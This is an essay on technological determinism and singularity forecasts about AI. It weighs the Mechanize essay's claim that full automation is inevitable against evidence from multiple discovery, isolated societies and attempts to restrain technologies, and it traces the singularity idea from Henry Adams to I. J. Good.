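# Technological Determinism and the Singularity as Beliefs about the Future of AI

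## What technological determinism and the singularity mean

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops according to its own logic and that this development largely determines how society changes. The technological singularity is a predicted point at which superhuman intelligence makes technological progress too fast or strange for people to foresee. The debate about determinism began in the nineteenth century, over mills and steam engines, while discussion of a technological singularity began in the computer age.

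Discussions of artificial intelligence often combine technological determinism and the singularity. Someone who says that machines will soon outthink people, and that nobody can stop this, is predicting something like a singularity and also making an inevitability claim, which is a claim that some AI future will come whatever anyone decides. The two claims need different evidence, and a person can believe one without the other.

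### Two claims under one name

In *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847), Karl Marx wrote that the hand-mill "gives you society with the feudal lord" and that the steam-mill gives you the industrial capitalist. In *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), the historian Merritt Roe Smith credits this remark with launching the modern debate. Scholars still dispute whether Marx meant the remark as a general law, and most Marxists say he did not.

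Taken at face value, the remark means that a given technology brings a given social order with it. It does not explain where the steam-mill came from. A full determinism must also claim that each technology grows out of earlier technology and science in an order that nobody's preferences can change. Determinism is much weaker without this claim, because if people freely chose their machines, they could steer society by choosing different ones, however strongly machines shaped their lives.

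The economist Robert Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, examined the two claims separately. He believed that technology develops in a fixed sequence, so no society reaches the steam-mill without passing through the hand-mill, or nuclear power without passing through electricity. He gave three pieces of evidence. First, inventors often make the same discovery independently, as if working along a common frontier. Second, most advances are small steps. For example, nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to draw power from the atom in 1700. Third, he thought many scientists would be willing to say in general terms what technology could do 25 or even 50 years ahead.

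Heilbroner explained this evidence by two constraints, knowledge and manufacturing skill. Hero of Alexandria built a steam device in antiquity, but a working steam engine requires large, accurately cast iron cylinders and other industries that can supply and use it. Those industries need capital, which accumulates slowly. Heilbroner called the case plausible but unproven, and knew of no empirical studies that tested it. The evidence from simultaneous invention is also weaker than it looks, because inventions that seem identical often differ in important ways, as Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman (1999) point out in *Introductory essay*.

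Heilbroner was more cautious about technology's effects. Hand-mill technology needed craftsmen, who could work at home and at varying hours, while steam needed less skilled workers who came to a factory and kept to its timetable. So a technology does impose a pattern of work and supervision. But the Soviet Union called itself socialist while running much the same machinery as capitalist countries, so Heilbroner amended Marx to say that the steam-mill gives you the industrial manager, whoever owns the mill. Society also shapes technology. Manufacture with interchangeable parts appeared first in France, then in England, but did not become established in either country. It succeeded in America, where the government supported it, labour was expensive and there was no guild tradition to hinder it.

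Determinism comes in degrees. Strong determinism holds that the technologies, their order and their effects are fixed whatever people choose. Weak determinism holds that physics and competition make some outcomes much more likely than others. Heilbroner was close to strong determinism about the order of technologies but close to weak determinism about their effects, which he described with William James's phrase "soft determinism". In *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, the technology researcher danah boyd (2024) reduces the strong form to "if x, then y" and recommends thinking in probabilities. A new technology makes some futures easier to reach and others harder, much as chemotherapy changes a patient's chances without determining the outcome.

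MacKenzie and Wajcman judge the two claims differently. They consider it partly true that technology shapes society. Their example is the historian Lynn White's account of the stirrup, which let a rider fight from the saddle without falling off. Such mounted warfare was expensive, and White argued that Frankish society reorganised into feudalism to support the warriors. Yet the stirrup had no such effect in Anglo-Saxon England before the Norman Conquest, so other conditions must have mattered too.

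MacKenzie and Wajcman more firmly reject the idea that technology develops independently of society. The German chemical firm I. G. Farben learned to synthesise ammonia by combining gases at high pressure, then went on to make wood alcohol, and then petrol from coal. The American firm Du Pont also made ammonia and wood alcohol but did not go on to petrol, although each step looks like the natural next one in hindsight. I. G. Farben went further largely because the German government wanted fuel that did not depend on imports in wartime. MacKenzie and Wajcman accept that technical change can be compelling. Firms that compete in a market cannot go long without it, but this pressure comes from the way a society organises its economy.

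The political scientist Bruce Bimber, writing in the same collection as Smith, found three distinct ideas behind the word "determinism":

- **A norm.** People let efficiency and profit settle every decision about technology and stop weighing other values. Technology then escapes political control because people have given that control up.
- **A law of nature.** Technology and its effects unfold in a law-like way, whatever people value. Bimber called this the "nomological" sense.
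- **Unintended consequences.** People do choose, but the effects of their choices outrun what anyone foresaw or can control.

Bimber argued that only the law-of-nature sense should be called technological determinism, since the other two explain events partly by human attitudes or ignorance. Taylor Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, doubts that anyone who studies technology for a living holds the law-of-nature version. Dotson reads Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner, two critics of modern technology whom others often accuse of holding it, as describing a norm. A society can change a norm, unlike a law of nature. Heilbroner's conclusion is close to the first sense. He held that machines seem to drive history in periods when markets and science push technology forward and the institutions that might guide it are still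 rudimentary.

### The bicycle

The main rival to determinism is the social construction of technology, the view that social groups decide which designs succeed and what people use them for. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker (1984) built this approach from methods in the sociology of science and used the development of the bicycle as one of two illustrations.

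The high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s, known as the Ordinary or penny-farthing, had its pedals on a large front wheel. A larger wheel made the bicycle faster but made falls worse. The low, chain-driven "safety" bicycle later replaced it. Pinch and Bijker studied this history by starting from the groups for whom the machine meant something, though in hindsight the development seems to follow a straight line. For the Ordinary, *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists bicycle producers, young athletic riders, women cyclists and people who opposed cycling. According to a retelling in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2022), the young men liked sport and showing off, while women and older men wanted secure transport. UMSL's *The Social Construction*, a set of university teaching notes, also records moral objections to women on high wheels and concern about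 their dress.

Pinch and Bijker call this "interpretative flexibility". The same object was a fine sporting machine to one group and a hazard to another, and each group wanted a different improvement. The flexibility ends with "closure", when the groups stop disagreeing and one design becomes "the bicycle". The air-filled tyre shows how that can happen. Its makers offered it as a cure for vibration, which did not interest racing cyclists, and many people found it ugly or funny. Then riders on air tyres began to win races. The racers wanted the tyre too once people saw it as a way to go faster rather than a cure for vibration, although its engineering had not changed.

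This method gives failures as much weight as successes. Lawson's bicyclette, for example, did not sell, although in a straight-line history it is the immediate ancestor of the safety bicycle. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* describes a last stage of analysis, which connects the way a dispute closed to the wider culture.

The case is good evidence against the idea that technical merit alone decides which design succeeds, because the groups disagreed about what counted as merit. It is weaker evidence against Heilbroner, who claimed a fixed order only in broad outline, because every design in the dispute was a bicycle. Some pedal-driven two-wheeler may still have been likely to appear once workshops could make light wheels, chains and rubber tyres. Social choice may determine a machine's form over two decades, while knowledge and manufacturing skill determine which kinds of machine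 are possible over a century.

### Why the idea survives

According to Smith, historians who closely study the origins of technologies generally conclude that these technologies are social products and open to democratic control. The opposite view is common outside universities. Sally Wyatt, a scholar of science and technology studies, expressed this contrast in the title *Technological Determinism Is Dead; Long Live Technological Determinism* (2008).

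Wyatt's later chapter, *Technological Determinism* (2023), explains that determinism survives because it is simple and fits what most people experience, not because people are stupid. They buy and use devices with little idea of where they came from or how they work. Disputes over a telephone or a search engine are settled before customers encounter it, so it seems to have arrived by itself. Wyatt objects that determinism leaves no room for choice and "absolves us from responsibility" for the technologies people make, in a passage reproduced in STS Infrastructures (2019), an online archive for the field. Wyatt still told fellow scholars to take the belief seriously because it was unlikely to disappear.

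Incentives help keep technological determinism alive. boyd observes that venture capitalists want to hear "if x, then y" in a sales pitch, and so does the National Science Foundation, which funds much American research. Critics of technology also make deterministic claims. "Social media will destroy democracy" is as deterministic as the promise that social media will connect the world, and it too appeals to funders and makes a lively opinion piece.

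Dotson describes how the belief that technology has its own direction reinforces itself. Citizens and officials who hold it see government's job as helping people adapt, so government leaves the direction to companies and engineers. Technology then develops in ways nobody voted for, which makes the belief look true. Dotson's example is American farming in the mid-twentieth century, when the word "agribusiness" helped present large, centralised, industrial farms as the next stage of development. Officials then supported such farms with policy, which made them harder to avoid.

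Talk about AI often follows this pattern only halfway. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) takes the American senator Bernie Sanders as its main case. In an October 2025 video, Sanders said that everybody agrees AI will transform the country and, in the article's reading, presented it as a force acting on society from outside. But he also said that people disagree strongly about who will gain and who will lose, and called for a 32-hour week without loss of pay and higher taxes on the rich. He treated the arrival of AI as settled but its effects as open, so his position is only partly determinist. Treating the arrival as settled is the part that worries MacKenzie and Wajcman most, because people who assume that technology simply changes ask how to adapt to it and stop treating what to build as a political question.

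### AGI, superintelligence and three singularities

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, though people dispute the exact definition. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Other definitions require the ability to learn anything a person can learn, whether or not it is used for paid work. Two people can therefore agree on what a machine can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI, so a forecast of AGI means little unless the forecaster specifies a definition.

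Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, so a program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify. AGI could in principle exist for a long time without superintelligence following.

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it can mean a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. Ordinary exponential growth has no such point. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows enormously but is still finite at every date. If each doubling instead took half as long as the one before, starting with two years, then one year, then six months, the times would add up to four years, so an unlimited number of doublings would have to happen within four years. No physical process could do this, and most writers use the word loosely, with at least three different meanings among them.

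**Accelerating change.** On this view, technology improves exponentially because each generation of tools helps people build the next. The future is fairly predictable, since one can extend the curve to estimate when advances will arrive. The best-known advocate of this view is the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

The singularity can mean a horizon beyond which people can no longer predict what will happen. Once minds greater than human ones exist, people would have to be as clever as those minds to predict the future. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made this meaning popular.

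In an **intelligence explosion**, machines improve the design of machines, and each generation arrives faster than the last. This feedback loop doesn't require steady acceleration beforehand, so it could start after decades of slow progress.

Evidence for one of these may have no bearing on another. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a microchip, supports accelerating change in computing, but it does not show that a machine could redesign itself or that the results would baffle people. Accelerating change is even in tension with the horizon view, because a forecaster who extends the curve far past the arrival of superhuman machines is claiming to predict a period that, on the horizon view, cannot be predicted.

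Determinism does not imply any of the three. Heilbroner believed in a fixed sequence of technologies and expected an even faster pace of change, yet one of his arguments for the sequence was that technology makes no sudden leaps. A person can also consistently take the singularity seriously and reject strong determinism. For example, a campaigner may want governments to forbid building superintelligence because it would set off an intelligence explosion. If strong determinism were true, the campaign would be pointless.

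### Two questions

Believing in technological determinism or a coming singularity can affect what people do, even if the belief is false. The historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, quoted in Technology and Society, argued that technology may not drive history, but the belief among influential people that it does "has real consequences". For example, an investor who expects AGI within five years moves money today, whether or not AGI comes.

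The sociology of expectations studies how promises and forecasts about a technology attract money, people and rules, and so affect what is built. The extreme case is a self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief that comes true because people act on it and that would not have come true otherwise. It is hard to check whether a belief would have come true anyway. If powerful AI arrives in the year that someone predicted, the date alone does not show whether the forecaster understood the technology well or the forecast attracted the money and engineers that produced it. A belief is also not false just because the people who spread it profit from it or hold it with religious fervour.

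## The argument that technology follows a fixed path

In October 2025 the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that works towards automating the whole economy, published a short defence of strong determinism. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that physical limits and economic incentives have already largely settled which technologies people will develop, in what order and in what form, whatever anyone chooses now. It predicts that AI will replace human labour entirely, and it ends by inviting software engineers to join the company. The founders therefore have a commercial interest in the automation they call inevitable, which is a reason to check their argument carefully but does not make it wrong.

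### The Mechanize essay

Barnett and colleagues begin with their own company's choice between building AI agents that do whole jobs and building tools that help people do those jobs. They call this a false choice, because agents will be so much more useful than tools that somebody will build them anyway. They base this claim on a general theory of technology, which they argue for in four steps.

The argument starts from the fact that inventions depend on earlier inventions. Nobody can make a telescope before learning to grind lenses, or electric lighting before learning to generate electricity. On this view, these dependencies form a "tech tree" that people discover rather than design. Heilbroner made much the same argument in 1967 about why the steam-mill came after the hand-mill.

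Independent inventors often reach the same result at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that smelters still use to make aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both built jet engines in the late 1930s. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day, 14 February 1876. The authors conclude that an invention follows quickly once its prerequisites exist, and they apply this to language models. They infer from the revenue of the chip maker NVIDIA that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

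The third step uses evidence from societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from Europe for more than 10,000 years. Yet both societies had irrigated farming, street grids, the number zero, currency, a hereditary nobility and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution. They compare this to biology, where vertebrates and cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses) separately evolved camera-like eyes.

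According to this argument, people can give up a technology if a substitute works about as well and is nearly as cheap, but government bans can only delay a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage nothing else provides.

On this account, AI is such a technology. A machine could in principle do any task, so a country that declines AI will fall far behind the rest. AI that replaces people will also outcompete AI that merely assists them, because a cleaner with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. Proponents also argue that full automation would be good because it would bring abundance and medical cures, but the case for inevitability doesn't depend on that claim.

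Others in the AI industry have expressed the same idea more briefly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the New York Times in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible", a remark the journalist Garrison Lovely quotes in the newsletter Obsolete. Lovely also describes effective accelerationism, a Silicon Valley movement that derives the inevitability of AGI from the second law of thermodynamics. This derivation is weak because, under the second law, disorder in a closed system does not decrease, and this holds whether or not anyone builds AGI.

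Lovely replies that technology comes from deliberate human choices, and that people have shaped the forces behind it before. By itself, this does not answer Barnett and colleagues, who agree that people make choices but think the choices make no lasting difference, because another engineer will take the work that one refuses. The two sides disagree about what would have happened if people had chosen differently, and the main evidence on this is multiple discovery.

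### How often people invent the same thing

Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. Their cases date from between 1420 and 1901, according to the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010). One was the electric railroad, which at least six men claimed to have thought of. Kelly quotes Ogburn and Thomas on it: "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" They considered inventions inevitable once the preconditions are in place, but also unknowable in advance, which makes their list hard to use for forecasting AI.

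The sociologist Robert Merton took up the subject in 1961. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his boldest hypothesis, that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". Merton thought that a discovery with a single discoverer was the unusual case that needed explaining. Many of the chemist Henry Cavendish's discoveries stayed unknown until after his death, and other scientists made them again independently, which provides some support for Merton's view.

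Barnett and colleagues quote Merton in support of their view but leave out the limits he placed on it. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton wrote that inevitability "holds only under certain, still poorly identified, conditions". Historians usually don't know how many people tried and failed to solve a problem, so nobody knows how many competent people must work on one to make a solution likely within a given time. If a funder reduces the number of people working on a problem, for example by giving only one grant per problem to avoid duplication, the discovery may become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while. Merton's version of inevitability therefore depends on how many people a society sets to work on each problem.

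Lists of famous examples also can't show how common multiple discovery is. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, gathered studies that tried to measure the rate across whole fields:

- In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics, and 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to the result of their current project. If the average project was half finished, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%.
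- Hill and Stein used a database in which structural biologists deposit models of proteins before publication. More than one team had independently worked on 2.9% of the proteins.
- Between 1998 and 2014 the US patent office decided 1,329 disputes about who had invented something first. Set against 6.3 million successful applications, that is about 0.02%.

Clancy then estimates what would happen if a researcher dropped an idea. If the chance of somebody else publishing it is 3% in any year, the chance that nobody has published it after twenty years is 0.97 to the power of 20, or 54%. With a yearly chance of 2%, it is 67%. At these rates, most ordinary papers would probably still be unpublished two decades later. The calculation assumes that the yearly chance stays constant, but it could rise or fall over time.

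It also treats all ideas as equal, but scientists compete hardest for the results that look most valuable, which favours the determinists' case. In the protein data, models that more than one team had worked on received 26 citations over five years, against 17 for the others. If an important idea has a 10% chance of being rediscovered each year, the chance that it is still missing after twenty years falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that knowledge is like a tree whose main trunk is robust but whose branches and twigs could have grown in other places. Discoveries are most fragile when nobody sees their importance beforehand, because few people look for them.

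Multiple invention is far more common among major inventions. Brian Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, took about 190 important inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from a Wikipedia timeline and looked for other people who had worked on each. For 105, somebody else had at least described a workable version or made a serious attempt. In 72 cases, or 38%, more than one effort succeeded or nearly did. Stainless steel had seven discoverers in four countries. The overall rate hardly changed over the period and was similar for mechanical, chemical and electrical inventions.

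Potter had to make many judgement calls. It is often hard to tell whether two inventors worked independently. For example, Thomas Hancock patented a way to vulcanise rubber, apparently after examining a sample from Charles Goodyear. Even the case of the telephone is uncertain, since Potter could class Gray's work as either a serious attempt or only a description.

A further problem affects every such count. The lists contain only inventions that somebody made, so they can't show how many possible inventions everybody missed. A simple model makes the point. Suppose that, in some period, each possible invention gets 0.9 successful inventors on average, and that chance decides how many each one gets. The probability of exactly *k* inventors then follows the Poisson distribution:

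P(k) = e^(−0.9) × 0.9^k / k!

Under this formula, 41% of possible inventions have no inventor, 37% have one, and 23% have two or more. Among the inventions that somebody makes, 38% are multiples, the same share as the successes and near-successes on Potter's list. So the historical record could contain many multiples even if two in five possible inventions went unmade during the same period. Some of those would be made later, and others might not.

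Real inventors don't spread themselves so evenly across ideas. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that independently replaced the same earlier work in later citations. They found that breakthroughs usually arrive as multiples, as Merton said, but that the number of discoverers has a long tail that the Poisson model does not predict. A few ideas have many discoverers, which, for a given average, leaves more ideas with none. But their measure is indirect, because two papers can replace the same predecessor without containing the same discovery.

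### Isolated societies

The comparison of the Aztecs with the Spanish is in effect a natural experiment with only two cases, the Old World and the New, because Spain did not invent everything on the list. It received the number zero from India, for example, by way of the Arab world. Two cases can't show how reliable convergence is. The list also omits large differences, such as the iron, guns and ocean-going ships that the Spanish had in 1519 and the Aztecs lacked.

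In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, Luke Drago objects to the essay's use of the wheel as an example of convergence. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but not on carts, although the Maya built paved roads, one more than sixty miles long. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable draught animals. Drago answers that people could have pushed carts by hand, and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals. Whether or not the historians are right, the wheel was known in both hemispheres but used for transport in only one.

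Mexico has plenty of wheels now, but Europeans brought the cart there. A society that copies a technology from a conqueror has not shown that it would have invented the technology itself. Drago also considers the determinist's reply that Mexico now has wheels unfalsifiable, because it amounts to saying that every technology spreads eventually.

The choice of societies can also bias the result. In *No True Scotland*, Maas warns against defining civilizations by their monuments, roads and armies and then concluding that all civilizations develop them. Cahokia, a North American city, had a complex hierarchical society but no writing system. If such places don't count as civilizations, convergence is true by definition. Maas accepts that recent societies are a better guide to the present than ancient ones, but finds no principled reason to exclude the older cases.

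Modern science offers cleaner evidence. As Clancy reports, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger studied the First World War, which cut scientists in the Allied countries off from those in the Central Powers. The share of citations to work from the other side fell by 85%. The titles of the two groups' papers grew less alike in each year of the war, whereas the groups should have kept working on similar things if science followed a fixed path. The gap stopped growing when journals began to circulate again, but it did not fully close.

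The Cold War lasted longer and had a similar effect on mathematics. Soviet mathematicians around Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold developed fields that Americans had worked on much less. After the Soviet Union opened up, a Soviet colleague helped the American mathematician Persi Diaconis with a problem he had been unable to solve for twenty years. But American mathematics doesn't seem to have changed dramatically once the Soviet results arrived, so the two sides may have shared the most important ideas or found them separately. This again fits Clancy's picture of a sturdy trunk of important ideas with accidental branches.

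### Four meanings of "inevitable"

People who call a technology inevitable may mean that somebody will invent it, that it will arrive at about a certain time, that it will take a particular form, or that it will have particular effects. Multiple discovery, in which several people independently discover or invent the same thing, supports some of these claims much more strongly than others.

**Invention.** The argument is well supported for ideas that many people can see are valuable and are trying to achieve. AI that can do most human work is such an idea. But the historical lists include only inventions that turned out to be possible, so they are not evidence of whether a given machine can be built. That evidence has to come from the study of AI itself.

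The timing of inventions is less certain. In 1926 the physicist Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for a device similar to the transistor, which Bell Labs patented in 1948. Potter thinks the materials of the 1920s would almost certainly have made a working version impossible, so in this case the prerequisites determined the date, though they don't always. Drago points out that Greeks built a geared astronomical computer in the second century BC and that nobody made machines as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Roman concrete disappeared for nearly two thousand years.

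The GPT-4 example also supports determinism less than it seems to. Barnett and colleagues use NVIDIA's revenue to estimate when enough computing power would be available, but that revenue depends on what customers decide to buy. Drago names other decisions that made modern AI arrive sooner. Google published its paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and wealthy donors funded OpenAI as a non-profit without expecting a return. Multiple discovery makes it likely that other people would have done the same within a few years, but it cannot be used to work out exactly how many.

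Drago argues that the founders of Mechanize don't act on their own belief, because people who think an outcome is certain don't need to recruit anyone to bring it about. He compares them to Marx, who called revolution a law of history but also wrote a pamphlet urging workers to start one. This criticism goes too far. The founders acknowledge in their essay that people can hasten or delay automation, and someone who believes full automation would save lives has a reason to want it sooner. But they can't also say that choices about AI don't matter, because by their own account, whether medical cures arrive in time for people now alive depends on what people do.

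Charles Parsons and Gustaf de Laval both invented steam turbines in the 1880s, but of different types. Whether this counts as convergence depends on how broadly "the steam turbine" is defined. This matters a great deal for the Mechanize essay, because its opening question is about the form AI will take. The same advances in AI could lead to both agents that replace workers and tools that assist them, and the history of aluminium and jet engines gives little help in predicting which of them companies will build.

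Multiple discovery provides almost no support for claims about a technology's effects. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but Chinese requires thousands of characters, so casting and sorting the type was a huge task. With the small Latin alphabet, the technique helped transform European society. *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society* (2024) makes a similar argument from the history of atomic technology, whose effects depended heavily on when and where it emerged. Physicists in several countries might have found nuclear fission in the late 1930s, but its discovery on the eve of a world war mattered enormously.

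Individuals can also matter. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack. Critics of the Mechanize essay cite Petrov to show that one person can change the course of history. The case does show that a world with nuclear missiles had more than one possible future, though it has no bearing on whether somebody would have invented the missile.

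### Competition between societies

Multiple discovery might explain why an idea is hard to avoid, but a society can know about a technology and not use it. The political scientist Allan Dafoe has proposed a mechanism called "military–economic adaptationism" that would explain why societies adopt technologies. It works like natural selection. Some technologies help a society win wars or grow rich, and societies that decline them lose territory, trade or influence unless they copy their rivals. Eventually, nearly all the societies that remain use these technologies, even if most people in them would have preferred a world without them.

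This mechanism does not require anyone to believe in determinism, and it does not make technology independent of society. People still invent and choose technologies, but competition later removes some of their choices. In Dafoe's broader theory, competition is one of many kinds of pressure that select among technologies. The cyclists, racers and manufacturers who settled the design of the bicycle exerted another kind. Choice can therefore largely determine how a single design develops over a decade or two, as it did with the bicycle, even though most rival states end up with gunpowder over several centuries.

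Japan illustrates both scales. The Tokugawa shoguns kept foreign contact to a minimum for more than two centuries, and in that time Japan could ignore much of Europe's military technology. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades the country was industrialising rapidly. Japan's freedom had lasted for generations, but it ended when a stronger competitor appeared, as the theory predicts.

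More advanced technology does not always win. Maas notes that some complex states fell to rivals who lacked their technology, as in the collapse of the Bronze Age kingdoms, and that long supply chains can make a society more fragile. Historians also see mostly the survivors, which makes the winning technologies look more necessary than they were. The strength of the pressure varies too. In a later essay that Maas quotes, Heilbroner wrote that the path of technology is easier to explain where a capitalist "economic force field" guides it than in ancient China or Rome.

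This kind of determinism holds to the extent that societies compete hard and can't make binding agreements with each other. If competitors can agree on limits, as the 2026 proposals to slow AI assume, the competitive pressure weakens. Some critics of the Mechanize essay add that humanity may be getting better at coordinating, so the record of quarrelling states could understate what a better organised world might refuse. This is a fair objection to treating the past as a law, but it will lack evidence until such coordination succeeds on a technology that matters as much as AI.

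### Technologies that people tried to stop

If people can't refuse useful technologies, history should contain few successful refusals. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of people delaying, restraining or abandoning a technology, though many still need closer study. The research group AI Impacts has also investigated technologies that people resisted despite a strong incentive to build them. Barnett and colleagues accept that people refuse technologies with good substitutes or slow rewards, so the number of cases alone doesn't refute them. Their argument depends on whether their rule fits the important cases.

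Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that the United States nearly ended nuclear power. They explain that the country lost little by giving it up because people could use coal, oil, gas or hydroelectric dams instead. Whether this is right depends on which effects one counts. Coal is a good substitute judged by the electricity bill alone, but a poor one once air pollution and climate change are included. Fear of accidents also influenced the decision, which the rule does not account for.

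Drago draws a different lesson from energy. For a long time fossil fuels had no good substitute. Governments then subsidised renewable energy for years before it was competitive, and its costs eventually fell enough for it to compete. Whether a substitute exists is not always fixed by nature, so people who want to restrain a technology can sometimes make restraint possible by paying for an alternative.

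Nuclear weapons are the essay's main example of a technology that nobody could stop. They are far more powerful than conventional weapons, and many countries built and stockpiled them despite international efforts to limit their spread. But Germany and Japan could build nuclear weapons and have not, and South Africa built some and then dismantled them. The world's stockpile is much smaller than at its peak in the 1980s, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The bomb's invention may have been close to certain once the physics was known, but countries have still been able to choose whether to own it and what to do with it.

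In the 1990s the American government classified strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have let the authorities read encrypted messages. According to the essay, these efforts collapsed within five years because encryption software spread around the world over the internet. Restraint clearly failed here, but this is an easy case for determinism because one government was trying to control something that anyone could copy for free. Technologies that need rare materials or very large factories are easier for governments to control.

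The essay's older examples vary in quality. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad, which supports the essay's argument. The essay also argues that Catholic monarchies censored the printing press but failed to curtail the growth of Protestantism. In Spain and Italy, however, Protestantism never gained a large following. The press reached all of Europe, but its religious effects differed from country to country.

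The paper does not discuss Chinese silk, which is a counterexample to the idea that valuable technologies spread quickly. Silk was very valuable, so foreigners had good reason to learn how to make it, yet China kept the technique from spreading west for centuries. But China went on making silk and profiting from it, so this is not a case of humanity giving up a technology.

Barnett and colleagues find human cloning the hardest case, calling it an apparent "genuine counterexample". They reply that cloning would take many decades, if not centuries, to give a country a meaningful advantage, and that it has been feasible for only about one human generation, so people have not yet faced a real temptation. This reply is reasonable as far as it goes, but a country that cloned its most gifted scientists might expect a large advantage within thirty or forty years, and no country is known to have tried.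 A pause of one generation is also substantial, and many people who want to slow AI would be content with that much time to learn how to make it safe.

### Whether the rule explains the cases

Drago objects that Barnett and colleagues change their claim partway through the essay. They first claim that technologies appear almost by themselves once their prerequisites exist, but when they discuss the bans, they apply this only to technologies that offer a decisive advantage. Drago then argues that no evidence could disprove the narrower claim, because a defender can call the advantage decisive whenever people adopt a technology and not decisive whenever they refuse it.

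Some of the authors' explanations do look like this, for example that nuclear power had a substitute and that cloning was too slow. A defender could similarly say that Germany and Japan have no nuclear weapons because American protection is a substitute for them. Each answer is plausible, but the authors gave theirs after the outcome was known, and three adjustable conditions (the size of the advantage, its speed and the lack of a substitute) can explain almost any outcome.

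The rule can still be tested, because people can often measure whether a substitute exists and what it costs before a ban succeeds or fails. The phase-out of the gases that damaged the ozone layer fits the rule well, since chemical companies had alternatives to sell. In a proper test, judges would rate each technology in a large collection such as Maas's, using only what people knew at the time, and researchers would compare the ratings with the outcomes. The sample would also have to include technologies that nobody tried to stop. Without such a test, the rule is a sensible generalisation from a handful of cases, and is too weak to show that any technology is inevitable.

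Barnett and colleagues say that people can restrain a technology when a substitute works about as well for nearly the same price. The obvious substitute for AI agents that replace workers is AI that assists workers, an option they dismiss at the start of their essay. By their rule, societies could choose to restrict the agents if assisted workers can do almost as well as agents alone, but restrictions will fail if agents turn out to be many times cheaper.

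The example of the thousand robots may settle this for cleaning rooms, but it is less convincing for work in which customers want a person or somebody has to take legal responsibility for the result. Drago expects strong demand for tools that keep people competitive, because most people will want to keep earning a living. But he thinks this demand could disappear, since people who have lost their jobs have less money to spend on such tools. If he is right, the form AI takes depends partly on which kind companies develop first, and Barnett and colleagues say nobody can change that order.

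## The argument for a technological singularity

The Mechanize essay predicts that machines will replace human labour, but its argument does not require the machines to improve themselves. The argument for a technological singularity adds self-improvement. If intelligence produces technology, and technology can produce greater intelligence, then progress leads to further progress and may become extremely fast. The argument began as speculation about coal, and writers did not state its premises explicitly until more than a century later.

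### From coal to thinking machines

The American historian Henry Adams measured progress by the power people obtained from coal. In "A Law of Acceleration" (1904), a chapter of his autobiography, he estimated that this power doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900, roughly a 64-fold increase. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how Adams later extended this law to thought itself and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

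Adams calculated the date in a 1909 essay, using the rule that each phase of history lasts the square root of the time the previous phase lasted. If the mechanical phase ran for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, the electrical phase would last about 17 years and the next one about four, so thought would reach its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted a century longer, the limit would come in about 2025. This cannot be a law of nature, because the answer depends on the unit of time. A 300-year phase would be followed by one of about 17 years if measured in years, but by one of 60 months, or five years, if measured as 3,600 months. Still, Adams had the idea that accelerating progress might reach a limit on a predictable date.

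The word "singularity" entered the discussion through the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1958, the year after von Neumann died, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about how ever-faster technological progress seemed to be leading to an "essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on as before. Ulam's paraphrase gives no date or mechanism for this singularity. Vinge (1993) observed in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that von Neumann apparently still had ordinary progress in mind, not the creation of superhuman minds.

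The statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a still better one. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Unlike Adams's argument, Good's requires only one machine that is better than people at designing machines.

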